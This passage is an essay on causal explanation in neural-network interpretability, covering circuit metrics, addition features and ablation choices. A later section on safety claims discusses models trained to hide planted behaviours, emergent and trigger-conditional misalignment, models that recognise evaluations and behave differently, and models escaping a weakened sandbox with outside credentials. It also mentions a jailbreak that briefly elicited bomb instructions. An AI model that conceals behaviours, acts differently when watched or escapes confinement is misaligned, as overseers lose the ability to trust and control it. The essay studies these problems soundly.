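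That is a legitimate counterfactual, but the same reasoning also counts against including the algorithm in the explanation. With a different architecture, the network might have added vectors instead of angles and still answered 3. If 7 + 8 was in its training data, it could have memorised the answer, as Nanda and colleagues' network at first memorised its training pairs. By premise 3, we should omit the algorithm too and say only that the network gives correct answers. To justify keeping the algorithm, we need to explain something that depends on it, such as the network's confidence or its success on pairs outside its training data.

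Facts about other networks are more relevant when the question is general. One network's frequencies are too specific to explain why transformers trained on modular addition tend to give less confident answers for some pairs than others, because the frequencies vary between training runs. Vector addition is a better candidate, since it would produce the pattern whichever frequencies a network learned.

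## How finely the behaviour itself is described

Questions about a single network can also be more or less general. "Why did the model answer 95?" and "Why did its answer end in 5?" concern the same output, but the question about the last digit ignores the rest of the answer, so its proportional cause can leave out more. Anyone who wants to explain a behaviour first has to settle what it is:

- Is it one output or a regularity across many?
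- Is it that a token came first, how probable the token was, or how far its logit exceeded a rival's?
- Does it cover one sentence pattern or a wide range of text?
- Is it a single token, such as the "I" at the start of a refusal, or a trait of the whole answer, such as being a refusal?

### Several questions about 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, their map of how features influence one output, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95 from 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. On one, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers promote a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for their last digits promote one for "the sum ends in 5". Some features work like entries in an addition table, such as one that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Together, the two paths promote 95.

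"The numbers ended in 6 and 9" is too specific an explanation of why the answer ended in 5, because 7 and 8, or 1 and 4, would have given the same last digit. "The sum ends in 5" is a better candidate. The rough size is irrelevant, since 76 + 59 also ends in 5.

The rough size alone doesn't quite explain why the answer was in the nineties, because the last digit also matters. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model picks the number closest to 92 with the right last digit. A last digit of 5 then gives 95, but a last digit of 8 gives 88, since 88 is closer to 92 than 98 is.

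| What we want to explain | Proportional cause in the simplified model |
| --- | --- |
| The answer ended in 5 | The sum ends in 5 |
| The answer was 95 | The sum is near 92 and ends in 5 |
| The answer was in the nineties | The sum is near 92 and ends in a digit from 0 to 6 |
| The answer was at most 5 away from 92 | The sum is near 92 |

(With a last digit of 7, the numbers 87 and 97 are equally close.)

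An experiment on a different text supports the division between the paths. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicts the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last digit changed and the decade did not, so the feature is a cause of the last digit.

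When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph shows none of these steps. The reply is another output, and it needs its own explanation. The researchers suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a different way. If so, the two paths explain the 95 but not the reply about carrying. One could test this by changing the features on the two paths and checking whether the model still says it carried the 1.

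Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposing that three mid-sized models add by applying a version of the Clock algorithm to a helix of numbers. The two accounts concern different models and may be compatible. On a helix with one turn for every ten numbers, the position along the helix gives the rough size and the position around it gives the last digit. The helix also plays a causal role in subtraction, multiplication and division, so it is a good candidate for explaining why a model can do several kinds of arithmetic, whereas the features for particular digits are better for explaining one sum.

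### A word or a refusal

Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues often explain a refusal by explaining that word. This is convenient, but a word and a trait of the whole answer can have different causes. In one case, a trick prompt got Claude to start giving instructions for a bomb. After one sentence, it broke off with "However" and declined to continue. One group of refusal features worked against "However" by promoting a direct refusal beginning with "I". Whether these features count for or against the output therefore depends on whether we are explaining the refusal or the word.

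To study refusals in general, the researchers made graphs for 200 harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. A feature that mattered in only one of these graphs could still belong in the explanation of that refusal.

### Three measures of the same word

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of every name. With the head switched off, the logits are 3 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 4 for "it", and no other word is possible.

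| Measure | Head off | Head on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most likely word | "it" | "Mary" |
| Probability of "Mary" | 26% | 67% |
| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | 2 | 2 |

The head helps explain why the model says "Mary" rather than "it", but not why it says "Mary" rather than "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it excludes heads like this one. The logit difference is the right choice for studying which name the model gives, but not for studying why it gives a name at all.

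Probability also has the drawback that it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which John gives something to Mary. They changed the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer became "John", and then patched in one head's output from the original sentence. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

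Two heads in this model are known to lower the logit of the correct name. The researchers detected both when they measured the logit difference, but missed one when they measured probability, because its effect was −0.022 and the threshold was about −0.027. After the change of name, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could have lowered it by much more than the threshold.

The measure can also change where a cause seems to be. Earlier work suggested that a model recalls a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower mainly at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of five neuron layers in GPT-2 XL and divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

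| How they altered the subject | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced it with a similar subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token has the larger effect by one measure and the smaller effect by the other.

The results also depended on which words the researchers altered. When they altered only the second "John", they missed most of the name movers, the heads that copy the answer. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary", almost every technique found all three name movers. Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that patching traces whatever information differs between the original sentence and the altered one. Altering the second "John" changes which name occurs twice, while altering the other two words changes the names themselves.

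### What replaces an ablated part

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, and they must choose what replaces the ablated activations. Replacing them with their average over sentences of the same form removes only the information that varies among those sentences. If a name comes next in all of them, the average preserves that information. Setting the activations to zero removes it too.

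Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the ablation method partly determines the task. Zero ablation is suitable if researchers want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if they take it for granted that the output will be a name and ask only which one. This is an experimental version of Sober and Shapiro's point that causal claims contain contrasts.

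Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer they had compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, it outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries useful information only about position, which is the same from text to text. Replacing that connection's activations with those from another text therefore doesn't affect the output, and the circuit can omit the connection. But setting the activations to zero destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the connection.

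Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, then found that three automatic methods based on swaps failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by swaps as well, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The apparent failure came from a difference in what was counted as background.

Some differences in method don't reflect a sensible difference in the question. Zhang and Nanda argue that random noise can disrupt the mechanism they want to study. The name movers normally gave the right name 58% of their attention, but with noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other.

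Wang and colleagues' circuit for sentences about John and Mary recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in their own test. Miller and colleagues varied the test method and got scores for the same circuit ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, while ablating at every word instead of particular ones lowered it. The version of the test that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median score well over 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

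Even the order of the arithmetic matters. If $F$ is the circuit's logit difference and $M$ is the model's, one can average each before dividing, or divide for each prompt and then average:

$\dfrac{\mathbb{E}[F]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} \quad \text{or} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{F}{M}\right]$

Suppose the model's difference is 4 on one prompt and the circuit's is 3, which is 75% of the model's. On a second prompt, the model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1, which is 200%. Averaging the differences across prompts and then dividing gives 89%, while dividing on each prompt and then averaging gives 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. In Miller and colleagues' tests, dividing first also gave substantially higher scores.

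Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. They were also systematically higher for one order of the names than for the other. The circuit therefore explains the average preference for "Mary" much better than it explains many of the individual predictions.

### Beyond the original sentences

A circuit can also fit one kind of sentence for reasons that don't apply to other kinds. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the same circuit on variants of the prompts, including some in which both names occur twice. The circuit did significantly better than the full model on these, even though a procedure that drops whichever name is repeated should fail on them.

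The circuit's heads for detecting repetition are active mainly at the second "John", which is always the wrong answer. One of the later heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but in the circuit it attends mostly to "John", so the circuit correctly suppresses that name. This difference can't show up in the original sentences, because they repeat only one name.

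Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit worked on Wikipedia sentences but failed on sentences with an added adverb, so a claim that it explains agreement has to specify which sentences it covers. Explaining agreement in sentences of a particular form is different from explaining agreement in English, and the circuit leaves out something that matters to agreement in English.

Specifying exactly what is being explained resolves only some disagreements. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting only if they share an explanatory goal and a way of simplifying the network. But the many explanations they found for their small networks all had the same goal.

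### Single outputs and regularities

Woodward argues that explaining a particular event may have no natural stopping point. As Carl Hempel observed in 1965, one can always describe an event in more detail, and the extra detail needs explaining too. For example, the electric field around an actual charged wire depends on every other charge nearby and on irregularities in the wire. Physicists usually explain only the part of the field that is due to the charge on the wire. That part recurs around any similar wire, so the explanation can ignore details peculiar to one case.

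The exact logits a network produces after "The keys to the cabinet" depend on almost everything that happens in the network. But an explanation of why plural subjects lead to plural verbs in sentences like this one can leave out details specific to keys and cabinets.

How soon an explanation can stop depends on how coarsely the outcome is described, not really on whether the outcome is an event or a regularity. That a model scored "are" higher than "is" in one sentence is a single event, and its explanation can stop when further detail would no longer change which verb scores higher. A regularity about the exact logits in a million sentences would require far more detail.

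Regularities do add the requirement that one explanation cover many cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, measure this with a quantity they call co-explanation. If $E$ is an explanation and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the observations, it is

$\log_2 P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E) - \sum_i \log_2 P(x_i \mid E)$

Suppose a model picks the plural verb in ten sentences, each with a plural subject and a singular noun next to the verb. One explanation is that it picks between singular and plural at random. Another is that it follows one rule throughout, and is equally likely to make every verb agree with the subject or every verb agree with the nearest noun. Both explanations give each plural verb a probability of 1/2. But the probability of all ten plural verbs is 1/1024 under the first explanation and 1/2 under the second, so the co-explanation is 0 bits for the first and 9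 bits for the second. Taken together, the ten outputs strongly favour the second explanation, although each one alone is equally likely under both.

Claude's feature for 6 and 9 has a similar advantage. It is also active in tables of astronomical measurements, where Claude seems to predict when an observation will end by adding its usual duration to the starting time. This is irrelevant to why Claude answered 95 on one occasion, but it matters a great deal for explaining why Claude can add in so many kinds of text.

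### Whether grain is only a matter of interest

People choose explananda that interest them, so if the proportional cause depends on the explanandum, proportionality may seem to reflect our interests instead of the network. Woodward accepts that interests influence the choice of question, but he thinks every theory of explanation has to allow for this. Once someone has chosen the question, the facts determine which details are irrelevant. For example, the rough size of a sum doesn't determine its last digit, whatever our interests are.

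Our interest in a coarse explanation doesn't guarantee that one exists. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff point out that if large-scale behaviour were extremely sensitive to microscopic detail, we would need to model quarks to model a bulldozer. Some of a network's behaviours could be this sensitive to the details of its activations, in which case no summary of the activations would explain them.

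*Autonomy Generalised* develops Woodward's account by arguing that lower-level detail can also be partly irrelevant. Once we hold the higher-level facts fixed, some details stop mattering while others still matter. For instance, once Claude's features represent a sum near 92 that ends in 5, which digits produced the 5 may no longer affect the answer, but could still affect how probable that answer is.

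This kind of defence does not fully answer Franklin-Hall's objection that interventionist standards recommend the wrong level. Conditional irrelevance shows at most that a coarse explanation is as good as a detailed one. If we prefer the coarse one because the detailed one is too hard to work out, our reason is pragmatic. Weslake thinks high-level explanations can be better regardless of our limitations, because they apply to a wider range of possible systems.

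Woodward replies that his standards are for choosing among explanations that people can produce. Nobody can derive the behaviour of the stock market from particle physics, so he sees little point in asking whether such a derivation would be a better explanation.

This reply is less convincing for neural networks, because researchers have all the parameters and can calculate the result of any intervention. Woodward even allows that someone can produce a derivation that no human can follow. He could answer that an explanation must show a pattern of dependence, and one run of the network shows only what happens in one case. Showing the pattern would take a huge number of runs or a summary of them, which a coarse variable provides. That is a good reason to want coarse variables, but it doesn't show that a complete list of the runs would explain less.

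The charge is partly right, because we choose which behaviour to explain. We also choose whether to prefer a short explanation to a complete one, unless surplus detail is itself a defect. But once we have chosen a behaviour, whether a given detail affects it does not depend on us. A researcher who has already found a feature can abuse the freedom to choose by looking for a behaviour that the feature happens to fit. Stating the outputs, the prompts and the measure before searching for the cause would prevent this.

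## What safety claims about a model require

A researcher who explains subject-verb agreement can choose which sentences the explanation covers. A company that is about to release a model has less choice, because its claims have to hold for requests that nobody has made yet. How detailed a description of the model must be depends on the kind of claim. If X is a harmful behaviour, such as deceiving users, claims about it mostly take one of four forms:

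| Claim | What has to be true | What the description can leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model contains a mechanism for X | Some part of the model produces X in some circumstance | The rest of the model |
| Changing this feature changes X | Intervening on the feature changes X in the stated circumstances | Whatever makes no difference to X there once the feature is fixed |
| The model will do X in new conditions | X occurs in all the new circumstances | Whatever makes no difference to X in the new circumstances |
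| The model has no mechanism for X | No part of the model produces X in any circumstance | Only what couldn't produce X in any circumstance |

The claim of absence negates the claim of existence. If $M(p, c)$ means that part $p$ produces X in circumstance $c$, then

$\neg\, \exists p\, \exists c\; M(p, c) \quad \text{is equivalent to} \quad \forall p\, \forall c\; \neg M(p, c)$

One example is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but showing that there is none requires ruling it out in every part of the model and in every circumstance. A coarse description omits nearly everything, which can make it ideal for a claim about control but also means it can't support a claim of absence on its own.

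### Finding a planted behaviour

Even if one example is enough, someone has to find it, and in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often current tools succeed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a geopolitical loyalty, and then trained the models not to confess. A language model acting as the investigator questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

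The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used another language model to write many different texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or change activations helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit. SAEs gave little benefit on any kind of model. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the investigator ignored it or failed to turn it into a hypothesis.

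An investigator can also succeed here without finding a mechanism, since the task is only to name the behaviour. Success may also depend on how readily the test models put that behaviour into words. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), the rate at which models verbalised a planted bias correlated strongly (0.79) with the success of prompt-only audits.

These success rates matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and an audit detects it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds something, the behaviour is certainly there. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden behaviour is still

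$\dfrac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$

So the clean result only roughly halves the original 10%.

### Control through a persona

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. This is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and others discovered in GPT-4o. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause using an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer:

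1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out misalignment, and picked 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen.
2. They steered the original model with each of these, by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at every token.
3. They kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.
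4. They steered the misaligned models the opposite way, to see whether the misalignment went down.

They labelled the strongest latent "toxic persona". It is active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones to near their original rates.

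This is good evidence for a claim about control. The coarse variable suits that claim because the same latent controlled the misalignment in each case, even though the fine-tuning data ranged from insecure code to bad advice about health or cars.

The toxic persona isn't required for misalignment, because several latents for sarcasm also cause it. Steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. No single latent produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models. The toxic persona may therefore be a proportional cause of the illegal recommendations, but it is too narrow to explain misalignment in general.

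Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a language model could grade it easily, and they could compare the model under study before and after a short period of fine-tuning. Their steering results show a latent's effect at the highest strength that keeps the answers coherent, which may be larger than its effect at ordinary values.

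### When a proportionate explanation is dangerous

Wang and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. This result covers only the prompts they tested, so it does not show that the problem is gone.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can behave well on standard questions and still be misaligned. The researchers studied three treatments for misalignment caused by bad training data: diluting the bad data with harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and adding a statement to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. All three worked on standard questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", but the misalignment came back when the questions were changed to resemble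 the training data.

| Training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers to altered questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions about fishing, seafood or the sea |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% with a request to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% with a request to answer as a Python string |
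| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% if the prompt mentions preparing a class |

The result in the last row overturns an earlier claim that models trained on that dataset show no emergent misalignment. Betley and others had found none, and suggested that the innocent reason for the requests prevented it.

The number of answers also limits what a clean test can establish. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight standard questions. If none of the 800 is misaligned, the average rate on those questions is below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but this puts no limit on the rate for questions about fishing.

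Two hypothetical models, A and B, illustrate what this means for proportionality. Both give harmful answers whenever a certain persona feature is active. In B, any mention of fish activates the feature.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Feature inactive, harmless answer | Feature inactive, harmless answer |
| Ordinary, but a researcher activates the feature | Harmful answer | Harmful answer |
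| About fishing | Feature inactive, harmless answer | Feature active, harmful answer |

A researcher who never asks about fishing sees only the first two rows. For both models, the best explanation of those rows is that the answers are harmless because the persona feature is inactive. That explanation is both enough and required, in Yablo's sense. B's link from fish to the persona makes no difference in these rows, so a proportionate explanation must omit it. Anyone who approves models for general use based on that explanation will approve B.

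A proportionate explanation can therefore be dangerous to rely on, but more detail about the same tests wouldn't make it safer. A complete record of B's activations on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the link either, because none of those questions trigger it. The link is somewhere in B's parameters, but someone would have to know to look for it there.

The remedy is to widen what is being explained. If it includes answers to questions about fishing, the link makes a difference, so a proportional explanation must mention it. Woodward's exhaustivity also requires this, but only for circumstances that someone has thought to include. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, the triggers were sometimes hard to guess. One set of GPT-4.1 models, trained to adopt a Hitler persona only in response to a prompt about unexpected characters, also adopted it at substantial rates when told never to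 adopt unexpected characters.

Measuring a coarse feature can still give a warning when behavioural tests do not. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent was clearly more active in models trained on only 5% bad data, although these models scored 0% for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on 5% insecure code were misaligned when they had to answer as Python strings. The latent's higher activation may therefore have reflected misalignment that the standard questions missed, but the two teams used different mixtures of data, so the match may be a coincidence.

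### Models that can tell they are in a test

A model may also recognise that someone is testing it, in which case every test differs from real use in a way that could affect the result. Anthropic's recent system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and risks, include evidence from inside the models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, although it has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 was significantly aware of being evaluated and did not always put this awareness into words.

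A representation of being tested needn't affect anything, so the useful experiment is to change it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the representations. The result, which thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes from the system card, was a modest increase in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Anthropic gives two interpretations:

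- The model behaves better when it thinks it is in a test, so it may cooperate with misuse more often in real use than the evaluations suggest.
- Asking whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then do the same in real use, and the evaluations would be accurate.

Both interpretations are compatible with the claim that changing the representation changes the behaviour. They imply different behaviour in new conditions because they differ on what activates the representation outside tests. thezvi says the second interpretation shouldn't be hard to test. One test could be to inhibit the same representations during real attempts at misuse. If the model cooperates more there too, it was using them to detect misuse.

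*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a more detailed measurement that Anthropic released with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of being tested to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

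cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious omission. The score amounts to a causal claim about each transcript, but it depends on a judge's reading of the evidence and not on an intervention. Even if every score is right, a choice that awareness shaped could be better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made.

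*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to confine the model), most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also says more often than earlier recent Claude models that it suspects it is being tested. The drop could reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests. Anthropic says the suspicion makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

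### Claims that nothing is there

Developers make claims of absence, usually as probabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, models Anthropic deliberately trained in adversarial ways, the training the models received and tests of their behaviour. For severe misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

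There is a good reason to treat the two separately. If misalignment shows up in a share $s$ of contexts, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen contexts all miss it is

$(1 - s)^n$

If $s$, the fraction of contexts in which a model misbehaves, is one half, a test of 20 randomly chosen contexts will miss the misbehaviour about one time in a million. If $s$ is one in 100,000, even a test of 1,000 contexts will miss it 99% of the time. Behavioural tests can therefore show that pervasive misalignment is very improbable, but they provide almost no evidence about misalignment with a rare trigger.

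Safety claims about a model can weaken without any new discovery about its internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving the company's models in cybersecurity evaluations.

One could instead try to support a claim of absence by looking inside the model, most obviously by searching an SAE's dictionary for latents related to X and finding none. Feature absorption is one obstacle, since a latent for X may be inactive while a narrower latent supplies the same direction. Another is that the dictionary leaves out part of the activations, between 1% and 15% of the variance in Marks and colleagues' agreement study.

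A simple example shows why the size of the missing part matters. Suppose the network produces X when its activation vector $x$ has a value above 0.5 along some direction $w$ of length 1. The SAE splits $x$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and an error $e$, so

$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e \;\le\; w \cdot \hat{x} + \|e\|$

Let $x$ have length 1 and let the reconstruction have a value of 0.2 along $w$. If the error accounts for 1% of the squared length of $x$, its length is 0.1 and the true value is at most 0.3, which rules out X. If the error accounts for 15%, its length is 0.39 and the true value could be as high as 0.59, so X remains possible even though nothing in the dictionary shows it.

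Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. If a feature were present in one token in a million and made up half the squared length of the activation vector there, a dictionary that missed it completely would lose only 0.00005 percentage points of its average score.

### Usefulness and completeness

Barez and colleagues distinguish two orientations in interpretability. The pragmatic one develops safety interventions and judges them on proxy tasks, while the ambitious one aims to understand the mechanisms completely. The argument for the pragmatic orientation is that an explanation can look convincing and still be wrong, whereas success at a task is hard to fake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give this idea a philosophical basis by distinguishing an explanation's accuracy from its fruitfulness. Accuracy is the probability the explanation assigns to the data researchers used to construct it,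 and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data they didn't yet have. Usefulness on a practical task is one form of fruitfulness.

SAEs have often done badly by this standard. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAE features were worse at detecting harmful intent than simple probes, which are classifiers trained directly on activations. Probes have the advantage of training on labelled examples of what they detect, so the comparison is less informative about harms that nobody has thought of.

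Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether tools that inspect a model's internals help predict its decisions on new inputs. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Each version followed a random rule that used one to four of the ten facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, others gave a false explanation, and others gave none. An agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest.

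When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, tools that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the sensitivity scores tracked which facts affected the decision. The outputs of most other tools mainly reflected the facts and values in the input, whether or not the rule used them. By the standard of proportionality, those tools returned mostly surplus detail.

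The pragmatic standard works for claims about existence, control and new conditions, because researchers can check the answer. It works less well for claims of absence, because scoring a tool on whether it correctly reports that a model has no mechanism for X would require a model already known to have none. Researchers can plant behaviours and measure how often a tool detects them, but the resulting detection rate covers only the kinds of behaviour they thought to plant. This limitation is the best argument for full decomposition, since an account that covered every part of a network would leave no part where a mechanism could go unnoticed. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

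A complete description isn't sufficient, however. A full list of a network's parameters doesn't show which inputs lead to X. Full detail isn't necessary either. In the example with the 1% error, a coarse description ruled out X because it came with a limit on how much the omitted part could contribute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a promising approach of this general kind. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee something about its performance with less work than checking every input. To show that X is absent, the guarantee would have to cover every direction that could lead to X, on every input the model might receive.
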